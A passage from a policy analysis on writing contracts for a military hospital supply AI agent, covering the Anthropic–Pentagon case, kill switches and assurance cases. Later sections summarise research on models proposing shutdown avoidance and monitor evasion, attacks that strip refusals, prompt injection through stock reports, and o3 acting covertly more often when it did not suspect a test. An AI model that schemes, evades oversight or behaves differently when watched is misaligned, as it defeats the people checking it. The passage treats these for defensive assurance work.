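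On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The 2018 law at issue covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for reading "deny" as merely declining to allow something. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deliberately subversive and deceptive acts.

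The most useful part of the appeals ruling for a drafter concerns updates. The law firm Jones Walker had expected the technical case against Anthropic to fail if the appeals judges agreed with Lin that the company cannot change a model after delivery. But the majority considered future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each one through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Any company that trains models shapes new versions this way, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Contracts with any supplier should therefore control how new versions are delivered.

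On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designations predate the memorandum by three months, so these cases are unlikely to settle what its four definitions mean. Nguyen thinks the no-disable clause settles who controls a system in use, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do.

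The US government has also used a supplier's power to cut people off. A week after the president signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An allied government that copied the no-disable clause word for word would still be exposed to such an order, because the clause restricts companies and adversaries but not the US government.

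The drafter of the supply agent's contract has three main options:

- **The supplier runs the agent on its own servers.** It can repair faults quickly, but it can also switch the agent off, which the memorandum forbids.
- **The supplier can reach the installed agent, but only with approval.** Repairs then wait for an official. At 200 misrouted orders a day, a day's wait is costly unless a clerk has already stopped the agent.
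- **The supplier has no access after delivery.** The department needs its own staff to install and restore versions, and some repairs will take longer.

The third option fits the memorandum best. The contract might read: "The supplier shall have no access to the installed agent. Only the department may install a new version, after repeating the acceptance tests. The department shall be able to restore the last accepted version within one hour, without the supplier's help."

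If the supplier insists on limits on use, the contract should list them, name the official who can request an exception, set a deadline for the answer and specify what happens after a breach. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so a supplier with the right to end the contract should have to give at least that much notice.

### Steerability against security

An agent that changes course easily for its owner may do the same for an intruder. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, published in January 2026, suggests that this can take very little text. Its experiment, described earlier, compared two short endings to a prompt, one against interruption and one in favor of openness. The table shows how often six versions of the Qwen3 model proposed behavior such as avoiding shutdown or evading monitoring after each ending.

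| Qwen3 model | "No interruption" ending | "Openness" ending | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 4 billion, follows instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30 billion parameters, base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.6 |
| 30 billion, follows instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 30 billion, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

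The models trained to follow instructions or to reason had much larger gaps than the base models, so the training that makes a model useful to its owner also makes it more responsive to anyone else who can send it text. The study also tested whether more capable models become harder to steer, and found no sign that they do. But the evidence on size is limited, because the percentages are consistent with only about 71 scored answers per model, which makes the difference between 4.2 and 2.8 percent a single answer.

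Some of the improvement came from refusals. The larger instruction-following model refused 20 percent of the tasks on safety grounds with the "openness" ending, compared with 13 percent for the other ending. A supply agent that became safer by refusing orders would create a different problem for the hospitals.

The results show how much a few words can affect a model once it reads them, but not how easily an outsider could get them in front of it, because the experimenter provided both endings. An outsider's obvious route to the supply agent is the free-text box in a stock report.

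The study also argues that if anyone can download a model's weights, an attacker can retrain or edit the model as well as write prompts, and can strip out its trained refusals. It concludes that the only widely used way to keep a model steerable for its builders but not for attackers is to keep the weights private and offer the model as an online service, where the provider can watch for misuse and update its defenses.

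That arrangement also lets the supplier disable the system, so a national security buyer can't simply adopt it. One possible compromise, as with the government version of Claude, is to keep the weights private and give the supplier no access to the installed copy. But then the department has to guard the weights and watch for misuse itself.

The drafter can also restrict who can steer the agent, without making it less responsive. The contract could allow priority changes only from the control desk, after a secure login, and require a second person to confirm any change of more than five days to the blood reserve target. A conventional program could reject any target above 20 days, whoever entered it. Confirmation takes time, so the one-hour deadline in the steerability requirement should start when the first person enters the change. The department should then run two tests, one in which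 authorized staff change the target and one in which attackers try to change it through stock reports. The agent should have to pass both, because it could pass the first by obeying everyone or the second by ignoring everyone.

### Resistance to modification against repair

Some suppliers may call a model "robust" because it resists retraining. The memorandum's definition doesn't require this, since it is about maintaining performance, but a buyer could have good reason to want it. If an enemy captured a field computer with the supply agent on it, resistance to retraining would make the model harder to misuse.

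But suppliers also repair models by retraining them. The January 2026 study describes a proposed defense that sets a model's parameters so that small amounts of further training either fail to produce the intended change or damage the model's general abilities. This defense affects the supplier's training in the same way as an enemy's. If the hospitals adopt a new code for boxes of ten, the supplier might be unable to teach it to the agent, or might succeed and find that the agent now misreads other parts of the form.

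*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach by filtering dangerous material out of a model's training text. Missing knowledge is probably harder for an attacker to restore than a trained refusal is to remove, but it may be just as hard to restore for a legitimate purpose. A model that has read nothing about nerve agents might not recognize why a hospital suddenly needs large amounts of the antidote atropine.

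These repair difficulties are inferred from how the defenses work, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration. The protection is uncertain too. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can get past such defenses, and the January study describes the parameter-setting method as a deterrent, not a complete defense. A buyer could end up with a model that is hard to repair and still easy to attack.

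Leaving a model unprotected is also risky. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that retraining on a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals, and that even harmless retraining can weaken its safeguards. It also reports that developers often evaluate safety only on the original model. The department should therefore repeat both the security tests and the reliability tests after any repair.

The right choice depends on where the model runs. On guarded servers, controlling access protects the model without making it harder to repair, so the department does not need the model to resist retraining. Resistance is more useful on a field computer that an enemy might capture. The supplier can then keep an unprotected master copy, repair it, add the protection again and deliver a complete replacement. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic already replaces Claude models whole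 rather than patching them. The master copy would need strong security, since a thief could retrain it freely.

Either way, the contract can require the supplier to make a sample repair before acceptance. For example, the supplier could have ten days to teach the agent a new unit code, and the agent would then still have to pass all its original tests.

### Reliability against intervention

Checking orders prevents mistakes, but it also delays good orders and can make the people doing the checking less careful. Suppose a program monitors the supply agent's 1,000 daily orders, catches 99 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. The agent makes one mistake a day, so the expected numbers are

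bad orders flagged = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

good orders flagged = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99.

Only one of the roughly 11 flags the clerk receives each day is for a bad order, and that share falls as the agent improves.

| Agent's error rate | Bad orders flagged a day | Good orders flagged a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
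| 1 in 10,000 | 0.099 | 10.0 | 1% |

A clerk can review 11 flags in only about 11 minutes. The larger problem is that a clerk who releases every flagged order without reading it will be right ten times out of 11. If the clerk wrongly releases one in five of the bad orders that the program flags, the clerk would let through about 0.2 bad orders a day, compared with 0.01 that the program misses. The hospitals would then receive a bad order about every five days, almost always because the clerk released it.

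Experiments on automation support this concern. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched for engine faults. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant than when it varied. People did notice faults well when watching for them was their only task. A clerk who answers the telephone while reviewing orders is more like the participants who had several tasks.

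The most sensitive monitor may therefore not be the best one. Suppose another program catches only 90 percent of bad orders but flags just one good order in 1,000. The clerk gets about two flags a day, and nearly half are correct. If the clerk takes them more seriously and releases only one flagged bad order in 20, a bad order reaches the hospitals about once a week instead of every five days. The figures for the clerk are invented, so the department would have to measure how its own clerks respond to each program.

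The deliberately wrong orders suggested earlier to test the clerk can also help. Adding five a day would raise the share of the first program's flags that are correct from 9 to 37 percent, which would give the clerk a reason to read each one.

Delays to good orders need their own limit because some delays are dangerous. If one order in 100 is for blood, the first program will wrongly hold a good blood order about once every ten days. The agent in the earlier example makes a potentially lethal error about once every 100 days, so the program delays roughly ten good blood orders for each such error it catches. That is worthwhile if each delay lasts five minutes, but it may not be if the order waits until morning. The contract could require the clerk to call the hospital and decide on any flagged blood order within five minutes, but allow an hour for bandages.

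### Settling the conflicts in the contract

The drafter can settle most of these conflicts before the system goes into use. The first step is to name who holds each power, including those nobody expects to need.

| Power over the supply agent | Holder | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reserve target | Medical command, through the control desk | A second person confirms large changes |
| Hold or cancel orders | Duty clerk | No approval needed |
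| Install a new version | The department's test office | Only after the acceptance tests |
| Restore the last accepted version | Duty officer | At any time |
| Prepare a repair | Supplier | No access to the installed agent |

The next step is to rank the properties for each operating mode. The minimum standards in the contract still apply, and the ranking determines which property takes priority when the operators cannot meet all the standards at once.

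| Mode | Comes first | Gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Reliability | Steerability, because large changes of target wait for a second person |
| Mass casualties | Robustness | Controllability, because only orders for blood and drugs wait for review |
| Suspected intrusion | Controllability | Steerability, because nobody may change the target |
| First week after an update | Controllability | Reliability, because non-urgent orders wait an hour at the warehouse |

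Someone also has to decide when each mode begins and ends. If the agent switched to the mass-casualty mode by itself, an intruder could turn off most of the reviews by forging a few stock reports. The duty officer should therefore declare the mode after confirming the emergency with a hospital by telephone.

Finally, the department should record what it gave up, who accepted the loss and when the decision expires. An entry might read: "In the mass-casualty mode, wrong orders for items other than blood and drugs may go out without review. We expect up to one a day at normal volume. The head of medical logistics accepts this until 1 June 2027."

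A record of this kind can't excuse a breach of the no-disable clause. The memorandum lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year to keep working with a company that has repeatedly violated its policies. Agencies must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. But the waivers are exceptions to the duty to end the company's contracts, and they don't clearly permit an agency to buy a system that the supplier can still switch off.

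## Turning the definitions into requirements for high-assurance systems

Every clause in the supply agent's contract is several times longer than the definition it enforces. Systems engineers can use the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 to judge whether a requirement needs that much detail. Under the standard, a requirement should be, among other things, unambiguous (it has only one meaning), singular (it places one duty on one subject) and verifiable (a tester can find out whether the subject has met it). The standard also suggests a sentence pattern (condition, subject, action, object, constraint) and warns against loophole phrases such as "as appropriate".

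### How the definitions measure up

The White House's definitions are useful, although they aren't requirements. They separate problems that call for different tests, so a buyer who rejects the supply agent can say whether it sent wrong orders or its operators couldn't stop it. Two of them reuse standard wording that suppliers' engineers already know. The definitions also give all national security agencies the same four terms to put in their contracts, so a supplier that sells to both the Army and the CIA can organize its test reports under one set of headings.

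The definitions work much less well as requirements. "Internal behavior" has more than one meaning, and the definitions of steerability and controllability don't name a subject. Words such as "required" and "given" also depend on documents that somebody else has to write, which is acceptable only if those documents exist.

The phrase "as needed" in the definition of controllability is a loophole of the kind the standard warns about. Suppose the agent orders 60 units of blood for a hospital that normally uses 40, the clerk lets the order through, and the extra blood expires. The department can argue that the clerk needed to act, and the clerk can reply that a busy hospital might have used the blood. The definition supports both arguments. If a rule required the clerk to call the hospital about any order more than 25 percent above its usual consumption, it would be clear that the clerk had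 to call about this one.

None of the four definitions specifies a time limit, an actor, an adversary or required evidence. The only threshold is "without failure", which hardly any useful system could meet for the length of a contract.

### Whether later guidance will supply the detail

Nguyen writes in his half of the piece with Horowitz that "the standard is precise", but his explanation adds details that the definitions lack. He takes the standard to mean that a system is "severable the moment it goes wrong", which is a very strict time limit. He also concedes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", and expects the agencies to build those means.

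The memorandum leaves the detail to later guidance, so its definitions will be only as useful as that guidance. This approach is defensible, because an error rate that suits a supply agent would be unacceptable for a missile-warning system, and any number the president signed would soon be out of date.

| Document | Due | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | Rules for governance, implementation and reporting |
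| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October 2026 | Baseline security practices |
| Standard TEVV methods | 3 October 2026 | Methods for testing AI and for keeping high-security systems in order |
| Assessment framework under section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act | 1 June 2027 | Performance standards and testing procedures |

No published version of the first three had been found by early December 2026. The agencies may still have met their deadlines, because the strategy and the methods go to White House officials for review before publication, and parts of the methods may be classified.

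The instructions for these documents don't guarantee that they will fill the gaps. The risk strategy is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, so it could be complete without mentioning steerability. The policy on national security systems is more promising because it must be consistent with the section of the memorandum that contains the four words and, as far as appropriate, with M-25-21, the White House budget office's rules for civilian agencies. For AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety, those rules require testing before use and continued monitoring.

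Congress was no more specific in Section 1533, which tells the Pentagon to create a team to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the law sets no performance thresholds and leaves terms such as "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined. They think this is partly sensible because thresholds written into law are hard to change. They are more worried about the timetable, because the Pentagon does not have to finish assessing its major systems until 1 January 2028.

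The supply agent might not get an assessment even then, because a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year within the department. If ten people at each of the 40 hospitals use the agent, it has 400 users plus a few clerks, which is too few. As Basumallik and colleagues note, some very powerful systems may also have few users. An official can't assume the framework covers a system just because its failures could kill people.

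Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes what such guidance could contain, concentrating on two older terms, reliability and governability. It defines reliability as a model's tendency to do what its developers or users intend and not to do undesirable things. This definition is broader than the memorandum's. It treats as a reliability problem *scheming*, in which a model pursues unwanted goals while hiding its objectives or abilities.

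Apollo wants evaluators to test reliability by checking, among other things, whether a model tries to disable its oversight, deliberately underperforms, lies about its actions or secretly uses a forbidden tool. For governability, it proposes *control evaluations*, which check whether people could limit the damage and disengage the model if they failed to detect scheming. Testers would begin in controlled environments and move gradually from low-stakes to high-stakes use. Agencies would set acceptable failure rates beforehand and compare the results with them.

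These proposals supply evidence and a procedure for deciding on thresholds, which the memorandum lacks, but they do not set the thresholds. Apollo evaluates models for scheming, so it has an interest in the government adopting the proposals, but setting the limits before the test is good practice regardless of who recommends it. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research argues that section 1533 closely reflects the same priorities. It also points to section 6603, which requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk.

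A drafter who wants a threshold enforced should put it in the contract instead of relying on guidance, which needs people to apply it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), GAO, Congress's watchdog, counted 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. At that time, the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials also acknowledge that projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

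### Failure rates in industry and aviation

Older safety rules show how to choose a threshold. They allow fewer failures as the harm from a failure increases. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that works continuously, the limits are as follows.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the limit |
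|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | 11,400 years |

The supply agent makes a potentially lethal error about every 100 days, or 2,400 hours, which is about 42 times the rate allowed at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. A separate check on its orders could bring the rate within that limit if it missed fewer than one dangerous order in 42. Testing in normal use alone could not practically demonstrate this, because it would take about 34 years without a dangerous error to support the SIL 1 limit with 95 percent confidence.

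Aviation regulators use a similar scale. For large airplanes, a failure with "major" effects should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one less than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion. They also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A comparable rule for the supply agent would be that no single misreading by the model may send the wrong blood type to a patient.

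A drafter should not just copy one of these numbers into an AI contract, because engineers don't use testing to show that software meets them. IEC 61508 applies its numerical calculations to random hardware failures. For software, it prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). In aviation, DO-178C likewise sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical software it regulates. Many of these methods work only if engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do with a model's parameters. A supplier that promised "SIL 3" for the model alone would have no accepted way to show that the model met it.

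### What Directive 3000.09 adds

A drafter can borrow several of the missing parts, though not the numbers, from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive doesn't apply to the supply agent itself because it covers only weapon systems.

The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete an attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The equivalent for the supply agent would be permission to send blood orders only to the 40 listed hospitals, for 24 hours at a time. If nobody renewed the permission, the agent would stop ordering blood and alert the clerk. Unlike the memorandum's definition of controllability, which requires people to act, this rule makes the system stop when they do nothing.

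The directive also requires testers to find out whether a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries", and its definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. The same definition describes minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The mission condition matters because a weapon that never fired would make no unintended attacks, and the supply agent's contract limits handovers for much the same reason.

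Three named senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment requires a new review. Before approving a weapon for use, the officials must see evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This requires more than a stop button, because a weapon that operators can stop but engineers can't fix quickly will be out of service for a long time.

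The directive still relies on phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "sufficient confidence". It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing the development of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but sets no thresholds itself. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Under the 2026 defense act, the Pentagon must then notify Congress within 30 days.

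The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. No published revision could be found by early December, so anyone citing the 2023 text should first check the Pentagon's directives website. Horowitz considered the update sensible and already expected. But a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision could shorten testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. His concern is understandable given the statement in Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

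The scope of the revised directive is also uncertain. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Either of Congress's drafts of the 2027 defense act could eventually overrule parts of a revision made under the memorandum. The House draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force. The Senate draft goes into more detail.

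### Building an assurance case

When testing alone can't show that dangerous failures are rare enough, the supplier can present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. Suppose the department wants assurance that the supply agent won't send the wrong type of blood. A small conventional program already compares the blood type on each order with the type the hospital requested and blocks any mismatch. The supplier could build the case as follows.

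1. **State the claim.** "In the 40 listed hospitals, version 3 of the supply agent sends blood of a type the hospital did not request less than once in 100,000 hours."
2. **Divide it into smaller claims.** The program blocks every mismatch. No order can reach the warehouse without passing through the program. The program sees the blood type that the hospital actually requested. If the program fails, blood orders stop.
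3. **Explain why these are enough.** If all four hold, a wrong order can't leave. The argument doesn't cover a hospital that requests the wrong type, so the case has to say so.
4. **Attach evidence to each claim.** There are eight main blood types, so a tester can try all 64 combinations of requested and ordered types. Other testers try to send orders around the program, and then switch it off to see whether orders stop.
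5. **Look for reasons the argument could be wrong.** Engineers call these *defeaters*. Each needs an answer or a change to the system.
6. **Have someone independent review the case.** A named official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
7. **Reopen the case when something changes.** A new model, form or hospital could make an earlier answer wrong.

The fifth step often produces the useful discoveries. Suppose a hospital writes "O neg" by hand and the model reads it as "O pos". If the program gets the requested type from the model, it will find that the order matches the request and let the wrong blood through. All 64 tests would still have passed. The supplier can remove this defeater by having hospitals choose the blood type from a list and having the program read that choice directly. The program will also block safe substitutions, such as O-negative red cells for an A-positive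 patient, so the department has to decide how quickly a clerk can release them.

An assurance case can be a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. The department can reduce the risk of a paperwork exercise by paying a second team to find defeaters and by requiring the supplier to list the ones it hasn't resolved.

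### Evidence from a model that recognizes tests

An AI system may behave differently because it recognizes a test, a defeater that older safety cases rarely had to consider. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may well have closed.

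A model's ability to recognize tests matters more if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also more often mentioned that it might be in a test, and when the researchers edited its reasoning to remove such thoughts, covert actions became more common. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model recognizing the tests.

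Suppose the supply agent recognizes nine out of ten simulated orders as tests and never makes a mistake on those. A run of 2,995 orders without an error would normally show that the agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. But only about 300 of these orders test its normal behavior, so the run can only show that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong. If the agent recognizes every test, simulated orders provide no evidence about its normal behavior, however many are run.

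This problem affects some of the four properties more than others. A model that can't read a smudged form probably won't read it much better when it knows someone is checking. Evidence about steerability is more vulnerable, because a model with a competing objective could follow instructions during the test and ignore them later.

The department can test the agent on live stock reports while clerks place the real orders. The reports are genuine, so they contain no signs of a simulation, though the agent could still detect the test if its tools responded unusually. Once the agent is in service, the department can compare its error rate with the test results. If the agent got 5 orders in 10,000 wrong in the tests but gets 20 in 10,000 wrong in service under the same conditions, the department should reopen the assurance case.

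Looking inside the model may also help. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to models because assessments are less reliable when models recognize that they are being tested. Looking inside the model can still miss scheming, so Apollo also recommends control evaluations. For the supply agent, testers could replace the model with one that deliberately misroutes orders and see whether the clerks and the checking programs stop it. This evidence doesn't depend on the real model behaving honestly during the test, although a cleverer model might get around the safeguards in a way the testers missed.

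### One template for all four properties

A drafter can write all four requirements from one template with seven parts: condition, measure, threshold, confidence, actor, time and evidence. The table shows the template applied to the supply agent.

| | Reliability | Robustness | Steerability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The listed operating conditions | Forms outside the approved list | An authorized change to the blood reserve target | A fault that sends one order in five to the wrong hospital |
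| Measure | Orders with the wrong item, quantity or hospital, before review | Forms that lead to a wrong order, with handovers counted separately | Share of the requested change achieved, and changes in air transport and other critical stocks | Misrouted orders sent before the stop takes effect |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | 80 to 120 percent of the request, and at most 5 percent change elsewhere | At most ten |
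| Confidence | 95 percent | 95 percent | 95 percent that fewer than 1 change in 20 fails | 95 percent that clerks succeed at least 90 percent of the time |
| Actor | The supplier demonstrates it on orders the department chooses | The agent hands over and the duty clerk takes the form | Medical command, through the control desk | The duty clerk, without a superior's approval |
| Time | Before delivery, every quarter and after every change | Handover within two minutes | Within an hour, and until the next authorized change | Within 72 minutes of the start of the fault |
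| Evidence | 17,000 orders with at most ten wrong | 299 forms in a row without a wrong order | 59 changes in a row without a failure | 29 unannounced faults in a row stopped in time, on each shift |

The requirement for forged reports needs its own column, separate from the existing robustness column, because a pass on 299 honest but unfamiliar forms is little evidence of how the system handles forged ones. The new column should start with a description of the attacker, because the adversary is part of the condition that the requirement specifies.

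Dangerous errors also need a separate column and a threshold that reflects the harm. For blood types, the condition is any blood order under the listed operating conditions, and the measure is the number of orders sent with a type the hospital didn't request. The threshold is fewer than one in 100,000 hours. The supplier can't honestly enter "95 percent" under confidence, because reaching that level would take decades of testing in normal use. It should list the claims in its assurance case, the evidence for each and the defeaters that remain. The actor is the head of medical logistics, who has to accept the remaining risk in writing before the agent orders any blood, and again whenever the case changes.
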